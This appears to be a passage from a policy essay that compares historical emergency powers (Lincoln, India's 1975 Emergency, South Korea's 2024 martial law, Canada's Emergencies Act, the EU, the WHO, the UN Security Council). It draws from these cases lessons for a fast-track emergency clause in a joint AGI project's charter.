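On 6 August, Congress approved Lincoln's orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers in a clause of a bill that also raised soldiers' pay. The clause made the orders as valid as if Congress had authorised them in advance, but it did not mention habeas corpus. A broader resolution that would have approved the suspension of habeas corpus never reached a final vote, and Congress did not authorise the president to suspend it until March 1863. The 1863 act also gave officials a defence if people sued them over arrests made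 on the president's orders.

Members of Congress had little real choice about the army, because refusing to ratify would have put its legal basis in doubt in the middle of a war. Most members from the seceded states had left, and the Union had lost the war's first major battle, at Bull Run, on 21 July. Congress could still have ordered the release of prisoners, but it left that question open, and the army continued to hold people. When a legislature neither forgives nor condemns an unlawful act, the act remains unlawful, but the people it harms may get no help.

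The courts did little more to restrain Lincoln. In May 1861, after soldiers arrested John Merryman in Maryland, Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that Lincoln had no power to suspend habeas corpus. The general holding Merryman refused to produce him, and Lincoln did not comply with the ruling. In 1863 the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade by five votes to four. The majority thought he had not needed Congress's approval, but added that its later approval would have cured any defect.

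### India's Emergency and the rules of 1978

India's approval rule did not restrain the government in 1975. On 12 June a court in Allahabad found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law, and annulled her election to parliament. On the night of 25 June she had the president sign a proclamation of emergency on the ground of "internal disturbance". Police arrested opposition leaders overnight, and the cabinet learned of the proclamation only the next morning, when it gave its approval.

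The proclamation would lapse after two months unless both houses of parliament approved it. The upper house did so on 22 July and the lower house on 23 July, by 336 votes to 59. Several opposition leaders were in jail, and censors kept critical speeches out of the newspapers. Gandhi's Congress party had won 352 of the 518 elected seats in 1971, so the arrests did not decide the vote, but they made it harder for the opposition to persuade members of her party or the public.

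After that vote, the emergency could continue indefinitely. In August 1975 parliament amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the proclamation, and later postponed the election due in 1976. In April 1976 the Supreme Court held by four to one that detainees could not challenge their detention while the emergency lasted, although several high courts had ruled the other way. The government later passed over the dissenting judge, H. R. Khanna, for chief justice. Gandhi called an election for March 1977, lost it, and ended the emergency before leaving office.

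The new government amended the constitution again in 1978:

| Rule | In 1975 | After the 1978 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ground within India | "Internal disturbance" | Armed rebellion |
| Cabinet's role | No written decision required | The president needs the cabinet's decision in writing |
| Deadline for approval | Two months | One month |
| Votes needed in each house | A simple majority | A majority of all members and two-thirds of those voting |
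| Renewal | Not required | Every six months, by the same majority |
| Ending it early | Parliament had no specific power | A simple majority of the lower house can end it, and a tenth of its members can force a sitting within 14 days |
| Basic rights | The government could suspend the enforcement of any of them | The right to life and personal liberty, and some protections in criminal cases, always apply |

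Gandhi's 336 votes, which were 85% of those cast and well over half of all members, would easily have met the higher voting requirement. The narrower ground would have been a bigger obstacle, since India faced no armed rebellion in June 1975, but only if her cabinet or a court had insisted on it. The protected right to liberty would also have made it much harder for the Supreme Court to turn the detainees away. No Indian government has declared a national emergency since, perhaps because of these rules or because voters punished Gandhi in 1977.

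### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea's constitution uses a disapproval rule. The president can declare martial law alone, but must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly (151 of 300) demand it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He complained that the opposition-controlled Assembly had paralysed the government with 22 impeachment motions and budget cuts. According to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, the country was not at war or facing internal unrest.

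The martial law commander's first proclamation banned all political activity, including the Assembly's own, Asia Times reported. Police blocked the gates, and soldiers arrived by helicopter. Some members climbed the fence, including opposition leader Lee Jae-myung, who live-streamed his jump, according to JURIST's *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2025). Inside, staff piled up furniture to slow the soldiers. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4.30 a.m.

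The 190 to 0 vote was closer than it looks. If police and soldiers had kept out another 40 members, only 150 would have voted and the motion would have failed with no votes against it. Under an approval rule, keeping members out would have worked against Yoon, because martial law would have lapsed at the deadline without approval. But soldiers could have done a great deal of harm even within a 48-hour deadline, so a right to end the emergency quickly was more useful that night.

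Yoon obeyed a vote he had tried to prevent, which counts against Schmitt's doubts about legal limits. But he waited more than three hours, and some soldiers had been reluctant to use force against legislators. The vote gave soldiers, officials and the public a clear legal reason to treat martial law as over, much as Ackerman would have predicted, although Yoon might not have complied if the troops had been more willing to fight for him.

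The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December. Impeachment needed 200 votes, but only 195 members voted because most of Yoon's party stayed away. A week later the motion passed by 204 votes to 85, with 12 members of Yoon's party in favour, as CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea’s Impeachment* reports. The vote suspended Yoon from office and sent the case to the Constitutional Court.

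That court then had only six of its nine judges, and removing a president takes six votes, so a single judge could have kept Yoon in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill the vacancies, and the Assembly impeached him too. His successor appointed two more judges. In the translated verdict, *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the judges held that they could review a declaration of martial law. They removed Yoon by eight votes to none on 4 April 2025, 122 days after the declaration. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* notes that some judges wrote separately about procedure.

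Yoon also faces ten criminal cases, by the count of Hwang (2026), in *Two years after martial law*. Courts have so far reached these main verdicts:

- On 19 February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison. The judge found that he had used soldiers and police in an illegal attempt to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and hold unchecked power for a "considerable" time, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). An appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors want the death penalty, as EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports.
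- On 9 July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence. Yoon had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsified the proclamation to hide this, and used his guards to resist arrest, according to ICTJ's *South Korea’s Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026).
- On 4 December an appeals court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23. In that case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones to Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports. His former defence minister also received 23 years.

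The courts have not upheld every conviction. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned Han's 15-year sentence and sent his case back to the appeals court, according to Yonhap's *Top court overturns 15-year prison term for ex-PM Han* (2026).

The drone case illustrates the danger Rooney described, that emergency powers can tempt leaders to invite a crisis. An AGI project's reviewers would therefore need to examine what the emergency body did before the invocation as well as after it.

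### Canada's vote, inquiry and court cases

Under Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, a cabinet declaration of emergency takes effect at once, but the government must ask both chambers of parliament within seven sitting days to confirm it. If either chamber refuses, the emergency ends. If neither votes, a public order emergency lapses after 30 days unless the government extends it, which also requires a vote.

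The government used the act for the first time on 14 February 2022, after protesters against Covid-19 rules had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Banks could freeze protesters' accounts without a court order, and the police could ban gatherings in certain places. Police cleared most of central Ottawa the following weekend, before the House of Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had hinted that he would treat the vote as a test of confidence in his government, so members who opposed the emergency also had to consider the risk of an election. The government revoked the emergency two days later, while the Senate was still debating it.

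The act also required a public inquiry, which concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the very high legal standard for using the act (Bronskill, 2026, *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*). Its head, Justice Paul Rouleau, reached that view reluctantly and accepted that reasonable people could disagree. The inquiry also uncovered evidence that members did not have when they voted. The country's intelligence service had not found a threat to national security as its governing law defines one, although its director had advised Trudeau to use the act.

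In January 2024 the Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion. According to JURIST's *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024), Justice Richard Mosley also found that the measures had violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches, but rejected claims based on freedom of assembly and association. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal agreed that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers. Its summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), explains that parliament had defined an emergency narrowly to prevent a repeat of abuses under an older law. The government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that such an emergency existed or that existing laws were inadequate. According to Canadian Lawyer, police had resolved most of the protests outside Ottawa by talking to the protesters.

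The government complained that the judges were second-guessing its decision with "20/20 hindsight". Mosley had acknowledged the difficulty, writing that he might have supported the declaration if he had been in the cabinet at the time. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, according to *Emergencies Act Case* (2026) by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, one of the groups that challenged the declaration.

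The emergency lasted nine days, and the first ruling on whether it was lawful came 23 months later. That was too late to protect the protesters in 2022, but the ruling could restrain a future government because the courts read the act's definitions more strictly than the cabinet had. An AGI project might face only one major crisis, so its members could not rely on a court to improve the rules for the next one.

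### The US tariff ruling

The Canadian courts examined whether an emergency existed. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court considered the narrower question of what the president could do after declaring one.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports to deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the act to impose tariffs on nearly all imports. He changed the rates repeatedly, and the tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

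In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48, well short of a veto-proof majority, to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. The National Emergencies Act sets a deadline in calendar days for the House to vote, but the House had already adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for this purpose. The House majority could therefore avoid a vote without having to defend the tariffs.

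On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that the act's long list of powers never mentions tariffs or duties. No earlier president had used the act to impose them. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Roberts also objected that a president could impose unlimited tariffs by declaring an emergency, and that only a veto-proof majority in Congress could then stop him. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

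The justices did not decide whether the drug trade or the trade deficits were real emergencies. They ruled more than a year after Trump ordered the first of these tariffs, and by then the government had collected over $130 billion. According to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the government imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours of the ruling. That law caps such tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days. So the president could still act quickly, but under stricter limits that Congress had set in advance.

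Judges often find it easier to interpret what a power covers than to overrule an executive's view of a danger. A panel reviewing emergency actions in an AGI project would probably find the same. If the charter let the emergency body "take necessary measures", the panel would have to judge the crisis itself. If the charter listed specific powers, such as deploying a named model for defence and cutting off a rival's access to computing power, the panel would only have to check the body's actions against the list.

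### What reviewers need

These cases differ greatly in how quickly reviewers acted and how much they could still change. The table measures the time from the start of the emergency measures.

| Case | First vote by a legislature | Court ruling | What reviewers could still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, 1861 | 113 days | About a month, on habeas corpus | Detentions, but hardly the army |
| India, 1975 | 27 days | 10 months, on detention | Detentions and censorship |
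| Canada, 2022 | 7 days | 23 months | Account freezes at the vote, and very little by the ruling |
| South Korea, 2024 | 2½ hours | 122 days, on removing Yoon | Nearly everything |
| US tariffs, 2025–26 | 60 days, in the Senate only | Over a year for the Supreme Court | Future tariffs, and possibly past payments |

Reviewers first need to be able to meet. In South Korea, legislators had to reach a building that the president could surround with soldiers. An AGI project could let its founders vote remotely, but the emergency body might control the network they used, so they would need a separate channel and deputies who could vote for them. A fixed group of founders, rather than the emergency body, should be able to call the meeting. Members also need protection from arrest or suspension. India's parliament met on time, but some of the government's strongest critics were in jail.

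They also need information that the holder of the power does not control. South Korean members could see soldiers at the windows, so they did not need a secret report to understand what was happening. The Canadian parliament had to rely much more on the cabinet's account of the threat. An AGI crisis would probably be more like the Canadian case, because founders outside the emergency body could not tell from the news whether a rival was about to reach superintelligence. They would need access to logs and test results, their own staff in the datacentres, and permission to question the project's engineers directly.

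Finally, review after the fact works only if the measures can still be reversed when the reviewers vote. Yoon's soldiers could return to their barracks and Canadian banks could unfreeze accounts, but a release of model weights would be permanent. A charter could let the emergency body pause training, isolate a datacentre or restrict access immediately, while requiring prior consent for releasing weights or deleting the only copy of a model. Even then, later review would offer little protection if a rival's attack could be stopped only by deploying a powerful model at once, and nobody could be sure of switching that model off again.

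### When the emergency action succeeds

Sceptics can object that approval after a success is nearly automatic, because legislators seldom want to undo something that seems to have worked. By the time Congress voted in 1861, Lincoln had an army in the field, and by the time the House of Commons voted in 2022, the police had cleared the streets. South Korea's courts punished a president whose plan had failed, but if he had managed to arrest his opponents, there might have been no free Assembly to impeach him and no independent court to try him.

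Success is also poor evidence that a measure was needed. Suppose a project uses its fast-track clause 100 times, and 50 of those uses are unnecessary because the danger would have passed anyway. All 50 unnecessary uses appear to succeed, and so do 45 of the 50 necessary ones. Of these 95 apparent successes, 50 (53%) were unnecessary, and founders who approve every apparent success will approve all 50.

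The objection is weaker when applied to courts. Canadian judges ruled against an emergency declaration that had achieved its aim, though nobody lost office or went to prison as a result. Congress was also somewhat selective in 1861, ratifying Lincoln's military orders but not his suspension of habeas corpus. Reviewers may find it easier to criticise a successful action if they don't have to reverse it.

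A charter could make this easier by requiring separate votes on whether the emergency body acted lawfully and whether its measures should continue. The founders could then keep a defence that worked but still remove the director who exceeded the charter. The charter could also require the body, before acting, to record its evidence and the alternatives it rejected. Reviewers would then judge the decision on what the body knew at the time, which would answer the Canadian government's complaint about hindsight and make it harder to justify a reckless decision by its good result. The first approval vote should come within hours or days, while the outcome is still uncertain. These rules wouldn't help much if the emergency action succeeded in giving one member control of the project, because the founders would be voting on whether to punish someone they could no longer remove.

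## Emergency powers in international organisations

International organisations resemble a joint AGI project more closely than states do, because some of their members hold vetoes and they have no common parliament or army. To act quickly in a crisis, an organisation has to override its members' right to refuse, and few founding treaties contain a procedure for this. The political scientist Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that governments rarely expected these bodies to become powerful enough to need emergency rules. Two European treaties do contain such rules, which work very differently from each other.

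### The euro area's emergency vote

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM) lends to euro-area governments in severe financial trouble. It has 21 members, and their finance ministers normally approve loans by "mutual agreement", which means that no member votes against, although members may abstain. Even Malta, with less than 0.1% of the shares, can block a loan. The founding treaty of the European Stability Mechanism (2012) also provides a faster procedure:

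1. The European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB) must both conclude that failure to decide urgently on a loan would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area.
2. The ministers vote, with votes in proportion to their countries' capital shares. The loan needs 85% of the votes cast.
3. The ESM moves some of its reserves or paid-in capital into a separate emergency fund, to cover the risk of losses on the loan.

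A member therefore keeps its veto only if it holds more than 15% of the votes.

| Member or group | Share of votes | Can it block an emergency loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26.5% | Yes |
| France | 19.9% | Yes |
| Italy | 17.5% | Yes |
| Spain | 11.6% | No |
| Spain and Belgium | 15.02% | Yes, just |
| The Netherlands, Belgium, Greece and Austria | 14.4% | No |
| The 17 smallest members | 24.5% | Yes |

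If every member votes, 18 of the 21 lose their individual veto. If Germany abstained, and abstentions did not count as votes cast, Spain's share of the votes would rise to 15.8%, enough to block the loan alone.

An 85% threshold would be useful in Forethought's project. The US would keep its veto but could not act alone, because it would never hold more than 77.6% of the votes.

The emergency fund gives outvoted members some protection. Ministers can cancel it only by mutual agreement, so a member that opposed the loan can insist that the money stays set aside. But the money comes from capital and reserves that belong to all the members, so those who voted no also lose their share if the borrower defaults. The fund mainly makes it less likely that the ESM will have to ask them for more money. Members also cannot use the emergency vote to increase the ESM's authorised capital, which still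 requires mutual agreement.

The procedure satisfies Rossiter's rule that those who will hold an emergency power should not declare the emergency, because the Commission and the ECB, which declare it, have no vote on the loan. They still have some stake in the decision, since they negotiate the conditions that the borrower must accept. The procedure also suspends the veto for a single decision rather than for a period of time, so it needs no sunset clause. An AGI charter could copy this by letting a large majority approve one named deployment while members keep their vetoes on other matters.

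There seems to be no public record of the procedure being used, so nobody knows how well it would work under pressure. It may still have influenced votes that looked unanimous, because a small member has less to gain from holding out when it knows the others can outvote it.

### Article 122 and Russia's central-bank assets

The European Union froze the Russian central bank's assets in Europe, worth about €210 billion, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute for research on European policy, explains that all 27 governments had to renew the freeze every six months, so a single refusal would have released the money.

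Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union offered a way around that. It lets the Council, made up of national ministers, adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" that the Commission proposes. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and the European Parliament has no vote.

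On 12 December 2025 the Council used the article to immobilise the Russian assets indefinitely. Twenty-five governments voted in favour and two against, by written procedure, according to LaPresse's *Ukraine, EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025). South China Morning Post's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets* reported that the aim was to stop Hungary and Slovakia from vetoing the use of the money for Ukraine. At the time, EU leaders hoped to use the money to back a large loan.

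Before the vote, any one government could end the freeze by refusing to renew it. Now the freeze continues until the Council amends the regulation, which requires a Commission proposal and another qualified majority. Thirteen governments can block an amendment, as can any four that represent more than 35% of the population.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) argues for treating the frozen Russian assets as an economic emergency. The war had already hurt the EU's economy. In 2022 and 2023, growth in the median member state was 1.9 percentage points a year below the forecast made before the invasion. Russia's own finances had worsened in 2025, so it would probably spend any returned money on the war. That would pay for more sabotage and drone flights inside the EU and prolong the fighting, which would force European governments to spend more on Ukraine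 and on their own economies. The Council also stresses that the freeze is temporary and reversible, and the Commission must review it every year.

The opposing case is that the Council presented foreign policy as economics. *From Security to Economics* (2025), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, argues that the freeze is effectively permanent and mainly serves foreign-policy aims, so the Council breached the EU treaties by adopting it with a qualified majority. Almost any serious foreign threat has economic costs. If such costs are enough to justify Article 122, a majority could bypass the unanimity rule in many other disputes.

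The Council's prediction about how Russia would spend the money is plausible. Its claim of sudden urgency is weaker, because the assets were already frozen and the war was almost four years old. The most immediate danger was that a member might use its veto. The freeze can end only after Russia stops the war, pays enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic consequences for the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Council calls the measure temporary, but under these conditions it could last for decades. However, the Council did not confiscate the assets, and a later Council could still return them.

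| Choice in the clause | ESM emergency vote | Article 122, as used in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency? | The Commission and the ECB, which do not vote on the loan | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Who receives the power? | Ministers with 85% of the votes cast | Ministers with a qualified majority |
| What does it cover? | Loans and their conditions | Measures suited to "the economic situation" |
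| When does it end? | After one decision | When the Council amends the regulation |
| What protects outvoted members? | An emergency fund that each of them can preserve | A yearly review, and the courts |

Weimar governments stretched a clause about public security to cover economic policy, and the Council arguably did the reverse. An AGI project's members could similarly stretch a clause written for cyberattacks to cover a trade dispute with a rival, arguing that a richer rival could pay for more attacks. A list of decisions permanently excluded from the clause would still apply, whatever reason the emergency body gave.

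Outvoted members can also retaliate. SIEPS warns that countries strongly opposed to the freeze may block later EU decisions that need unanimity. It also warns that Article 122 lacks democratic control and openness. If the founders of an AGI project suspended a member's veto on one matter but still needed its consent on others, that member could retaliate in the same way. The threat of retaliation might discourage frivolous use of a fast-track clause, but it would not deter a majority that expected the emergency decision to settle everything.

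*‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* examines a proposal by the European Parliament to add a more general emergency clause to the treaty.

### Powers taken without a clause

Most international organisations have no emergency procedure, and several have gone beyond their normal powers and said this was necessary. Kreuder-Sonnen studied six cases in a 2019 book, which he summarises in *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations). He defines an organisation as using emergency powers if it escapes some of its usual checks, interferes with the rights of those it governs, and defends this as necessary in a crisis. He asks whether the powers became permanent (a ratchet) or the members cut them back (a rollback).

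**Security Council laws.** The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of which have permanent seats and vetoes. The UN Charter lets the Council impose binding measures to deal with threats to peace, which lawyers had understood to mean particular conflicts. The Council passed Resolution 1373 without a public debate less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' funds and tighten border controls, with no end date. Some of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that most states had not yet ratified. A Colombian diplomat on the Council later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" The Council used the same method for weapons of mass destruction in 2004 and for foreign fighters in 2014, a pattern Kreuder-Sonnen calls a ratchet.

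**Security Council blacklists.** The Council also ordered states to freeze the assets of named terrorism suspects, who had no right to a hearing. A Canadian court compared the system to Kafka's *The Trial*. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list. It could not take him off the UN list, but it annulled the EU regulation that enforced the listing in Europe. Under this pressure, the Council made a series of concessions, including creating an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal. The blacklists continued with better safeguards, which Kreuder-Sonnen counts as a rollback.

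**The WHO and SARS.** In 2003 the World Health Organization could publicise an outbreak only with the consent of the country concerned. When SARS, a new and often deadly form of pneumonia, spread from China, the WHO criticised the Chinese government in public and advised travellers to avoid ten areas in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Canada. Its members had never authorised such warnings. The outbreak ended within months, after 774 deaths, and most governments regarded the response as a success. In 2005 they gave the WHO legal authority for the power it had improvised, adopting rules that let its director-general declare an international health emergency and recommend measures.

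**The WHO and swine flu.** The director-general first used the new power on 25 April 2009, and declared a pandemic on 11 June. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) reports that the WHO had quietly dropped severity from its published definition of a pandemic in early May. The illness was fairly mild in the end. The expert committee that advised the director-general had met in secret, and some of its members had ties to vaccine companies. An official review found no direct evidence that the industry had influenced the decisions, but criticised the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest. Member states then demanded more openness. Kreuder-Sonnen calls this a rollback, although the director-general kept the power to declare emergencies.

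**The euro crisis.** The last two cases come from the EU's response to its debt crisis, which began in 2010. The ECB started buying government bonds and promised to buy more if necessary, in effect becoming a lender of last resort to governments, a role the EU treaties seemed to forbid. The ECB, the Commission and the International Monetary Fund, known together as the Troika, also dictated spending cuts and labour reforms to countries that needed loans. In 2015 Greece had to agree to let the Troika review, and potentially veto, any law on economic matters.

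In his 2019 article, Kreuder-Sonnen judged that most of these European powers were becoming permanent. Governments amended the EU treaty to allow for the ESM, and the Court of Justice upheld it. But he described the veto over Greek laws as still in force, although Greece had left its last loan programme in August 2018. The ESM is permanent, but it can use its harshest powers only while a country needs its money.

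### Why some powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the actors who gain from an emergency power try to keep it, and those who lose try to cut it back. The outcome depends on whether the relevant audience, mostly governments, courts and the informed public, thinks the power is proportionate. Each side therefore needs credible arguments, and external conditions make some easier to believe. People accept an emergency power more readily if the crisis still seems serious and the measures seem to have worked. They turn against it if it violates widely accepted rights, especially those of individuals.

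| Power | Conditions when members argued about it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council laws | Fear of terrorism was still high, and the laws restricted states more than individuals | Ratchet |
| Security Council blacklists | Fear had faded, and individuals had no hearing | Rollback, with the lists kept |
| WHO powers after SARS | The measures seemed to have worked, and few states had suffered | Ratchet |
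| WHO powers after swine flu | The illness was mild, and governments had bought vaccines they did not need | Rollback, with the main power kept |
| EU powers in the euro crisis | The crisis continued, but the measures hurt many people in debtor countries | Mostly ratchet |

The rival explanation is that powerful states keep the emergency powers they like. Kreuder-Sonnen's best evidence against it is the difference between the two Security Council cases. The US and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both powers in full, but had to make concessions on the blacklists.

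That comparison is less decisive than it looks. The blacklists worked only if European authorities froze the money, so Kadi's supporters had a European court that could stop enforcement, as well as good arguments. For the Security Council's laws, Kreuder-Sonnen's own article attributes the outcome mostly to institutional power and a favourable political climate. Brazil, India, Pakistan and many other states objected in 2004, but the permanent members could veto any attempt at repeal.

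The euro crisis is also a problem for the theory. Cuts to wages and health care severely affected individuals' rights, which should have helped the opponents, but the crisis was still going on, which should have helped the defenders. The theory has no rule for weighing these conditions against each other, so it could have explained either result.

Kreuder-Sonnen's work also suggests that vetoes can make emergency powers harder to remove, because repealing a measure takes broad agreement and the few members who benefit from it can block its repeal. If an AGI project's charter let five of the nine founders adopt an emergency measure but required six to repeal it, any four could keep a measure in force that they were too few to adopt. An expiry date would prevent them from doing so.

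The word "ratchet" can also exaggerate how strong a lasting power is. In the essay collection *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), Monika Heupel examines how the Security Council got states to accept its 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction. The Council worked with respected organisations, used reporting methods that governments already knew, and did not punish states that deliberately failed to comply. Some governments may have stopped objecting because the rule placed little burden on them. Heupel also notes that the Council has legislated on only three subjects, so states have accepted particular uses of the power more clearly than the power itself.

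Six cases are too few to settle whether proportionality or state power better explains how these disputes ended. The proportionality theory uses three conditions (how serious the crisis seemed, how well the measures worked, and how much they intruded), which form eight combinations even if each is a simple yes or no. The cases also influenced one another, since the WHO used its swine flu powers only because governments had approved of its response to SARS. A researcher who already knows how a dispute ended may also find the winning side's arguments more credible than people did at the time.

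The six cases cannot show how often emergency powers are rolled back either. If both euro-crisis cases count as ratchets, two of the six ended in rollback. Even in a random sample, that would be consistent with a true rollback rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%, and Kreuder-Sonnen did not choose the cases at random. All six involve organisations that took emergency powers. He acknowledges that many crises have not led to such powers, and that when organisations take them remains an open question.

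### The emergency trap

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue that an emergency power can produce further emergencies, which they call the "emergency trap". After a crisis, an organisation's members make an improvised power permanent. Officials can then declare the next emergency without breaking any rules, and people expect them to do so when a new danger appears. Declaring an emergency also increases the officials' own authority. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's main example is the path from SARS to swine flu.

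A simple model shows how the trap could work. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, a how much a false alarm would hurt the official responsible, and b how much missing a real danger would hurt them. A self-interested official declares an emergency when pb > (1 − p)a, or p > a/(a + b). Suppose b = 60. If declaring an emergency means breaking the organisation's rules, a might also be 60, so the official acts only if the danger is more than 50% likely to be real. If members legalise the power and a falls to 20, the threshold drops to 25%.

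Swine flu fits this story but doesn't prove it. In April 2009 Mexico had confirmed more than 60 deaths, and the virus seemed to kill unusually many young adults, so a cautious official might have declared an emergency without wanting more power. The change to the definition of a pandemic is more suspicious, although the review committee thought the new wording matched what the WHO had always meant.

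The Ebola epidemic of 2014 is harder to reconcile with the trap. The WHO already had emergency powers but waited until August to declare an emergency, months after the outbreak became known, and critics blamed it for acting too late. Perhaps the anger over swine flu had made its officials more afraid of false alarms. In the model, if a rises to 140, the official waits until the danger is 70% likely. Similarly, if the founders of an AGI project humiliated a director over an honest false alarm, the next director might hesitate when a rival really was about to overtake the project.

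Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen recommend that one body declare an emergency and another decide on the measures. Under the WHO's 2005 rules, the director-general does both and chooses the experts who advise on them. The ESM procedure separates the two tasks. Separating them removes much of the incentive to declare an emergency to gain power, but a body that gains nothing from declaring one may be slow to do so.

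Swine flu also showed that outsiders can give a declaration more power than the body making it intended. The WHO can't force governments to buy anything, but 22 European governments had signed contracts with drug companies that depended on the declaration of a pandemic, and 11 of these contracts took effect automatically. Similarly, countries might agree to cut off chip exports to a rival as soon as an AGI project declared an emergency. The project's emergency body could then start an economic war even if the founders had carefully limited its powers. The founders would need to know which outside agreements depended on the declaration before they decided who could make it.

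### Whether a written clause would help

In *Does Europe Need an Emergency Constitution?*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2023) asks whether rules written in advance could reduce the damage that the EU's improvised emergency measures do to its legal order. Such rules could specify who declares an emergency, limit the measures and let courts review them.

Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, doubts that this is the right remedy. In LSE's *Constitutionalising the EU in an age of emergencies* (2023), he argues that emergencies usually follow from earlier policy failures, and that leaders tolerate such failures more readily when they can fall back on exceptional measures. He would redesign the EU's normal institutions to cope with extreme events too. The Commission would become something like a government, and bodies such as the European Council, where national leaders meet,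 would disappear. In a longer article, *Constitutionalizing the EU in an age of emergencies*, he adds that a simpler and more democratic executive would be more closely tied to a critical public in hard times.

An AGI project could have the problem that White describes. If the founders knew that a fast-track clause would break any deadlock, they might put off agreeing on how to respond to a rival's progress. They could instead settle the likely responses in advance and keep delegates on call to take an ordinary vote within hours. This would deal with delays caused by slow procedures, but it would not help if a member understood the danger and still refused to consent.

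White's deeper reform, a stronger central executive, would be difficult for a joint AGI project to copy. It would weaken the members' vetoes all the time, whereas a fast-track clause weakens them only during a crisis. Small founding members could reasonably prefer the clause, since the project would have no electorate to hold a stronger executive to account.

Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, writing in the same collection as Heupel, argues that even governments that listen to their voters might not solve this problem. White sees the euro crisis as a time when leaders escaped democratic control, but Koenig-Archibugi replies that many of them followed public opinion at home. In early 2012, for example, Germans opposed bailout payments by 61% to 28%. On his view, the trouble was that each government answered only to its own voters, although its decisions affected people across Europe. White and Kreuder-Sonnen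 respond that agreement with opinion polls is not enough without open debate, and that Greeks had little control over what the Troika and Germany demanded. In an AGI project, American voters could likewise support the US government in taking an emergency measure that put everyone else at risk.

Markus Patberg, another contributor, raises two practical objections to an emergency constitution for the EU. Judges may not enforce it for fear of making a crisis worse, which he thinks is why the Court of Justice accepted the ECB's bond-buying plan. And emergency constitutions usually regulate temporary measures, such as curfews, while the EU tends to respond to crises by creating permanent institutions. White and Kreuder-Sonnen reply that a good emergency constitution would have to make judicial review effective and limit the creation of such institutions, though they admit the idea still has many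 problems.

Patberg's second objection applies to an AGI project too. An emergency body might set up a security office with control over the model weights, and that office could keep its staff and passwords after the emergency ended. An expiry date would help only if somebody outside the office could revoke its access.

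## Emergency clauses in drafts for AI treaties and AGI projects

Several authors have drafted emergency procedures for AI treaties or AGI projects, and some of the drafts are precise enough to test against the six choices in a fast-track clause. No government has adopted any of them, so they show which dangers their authors thought of but not whether the procedures would work.

### Powers to stop and powers to accelerate

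An emergency body might have the power to halt a training run or shut down a model. It might also have the power to accelerate, by deploying a half-tested model or raising a limit on training. The members of a joint AGI project would probably want the power to accelerate if a rival were about to overtake them, but most drafts grant mainly powers to stop.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a proposal from November, gives only examples of emergency measures that stop activities: suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing flows of money. Its model is the WHO's emergency committee, but the WHO can only recommend measures, so that model shows how to declare an emergency but not how to freeze anything.

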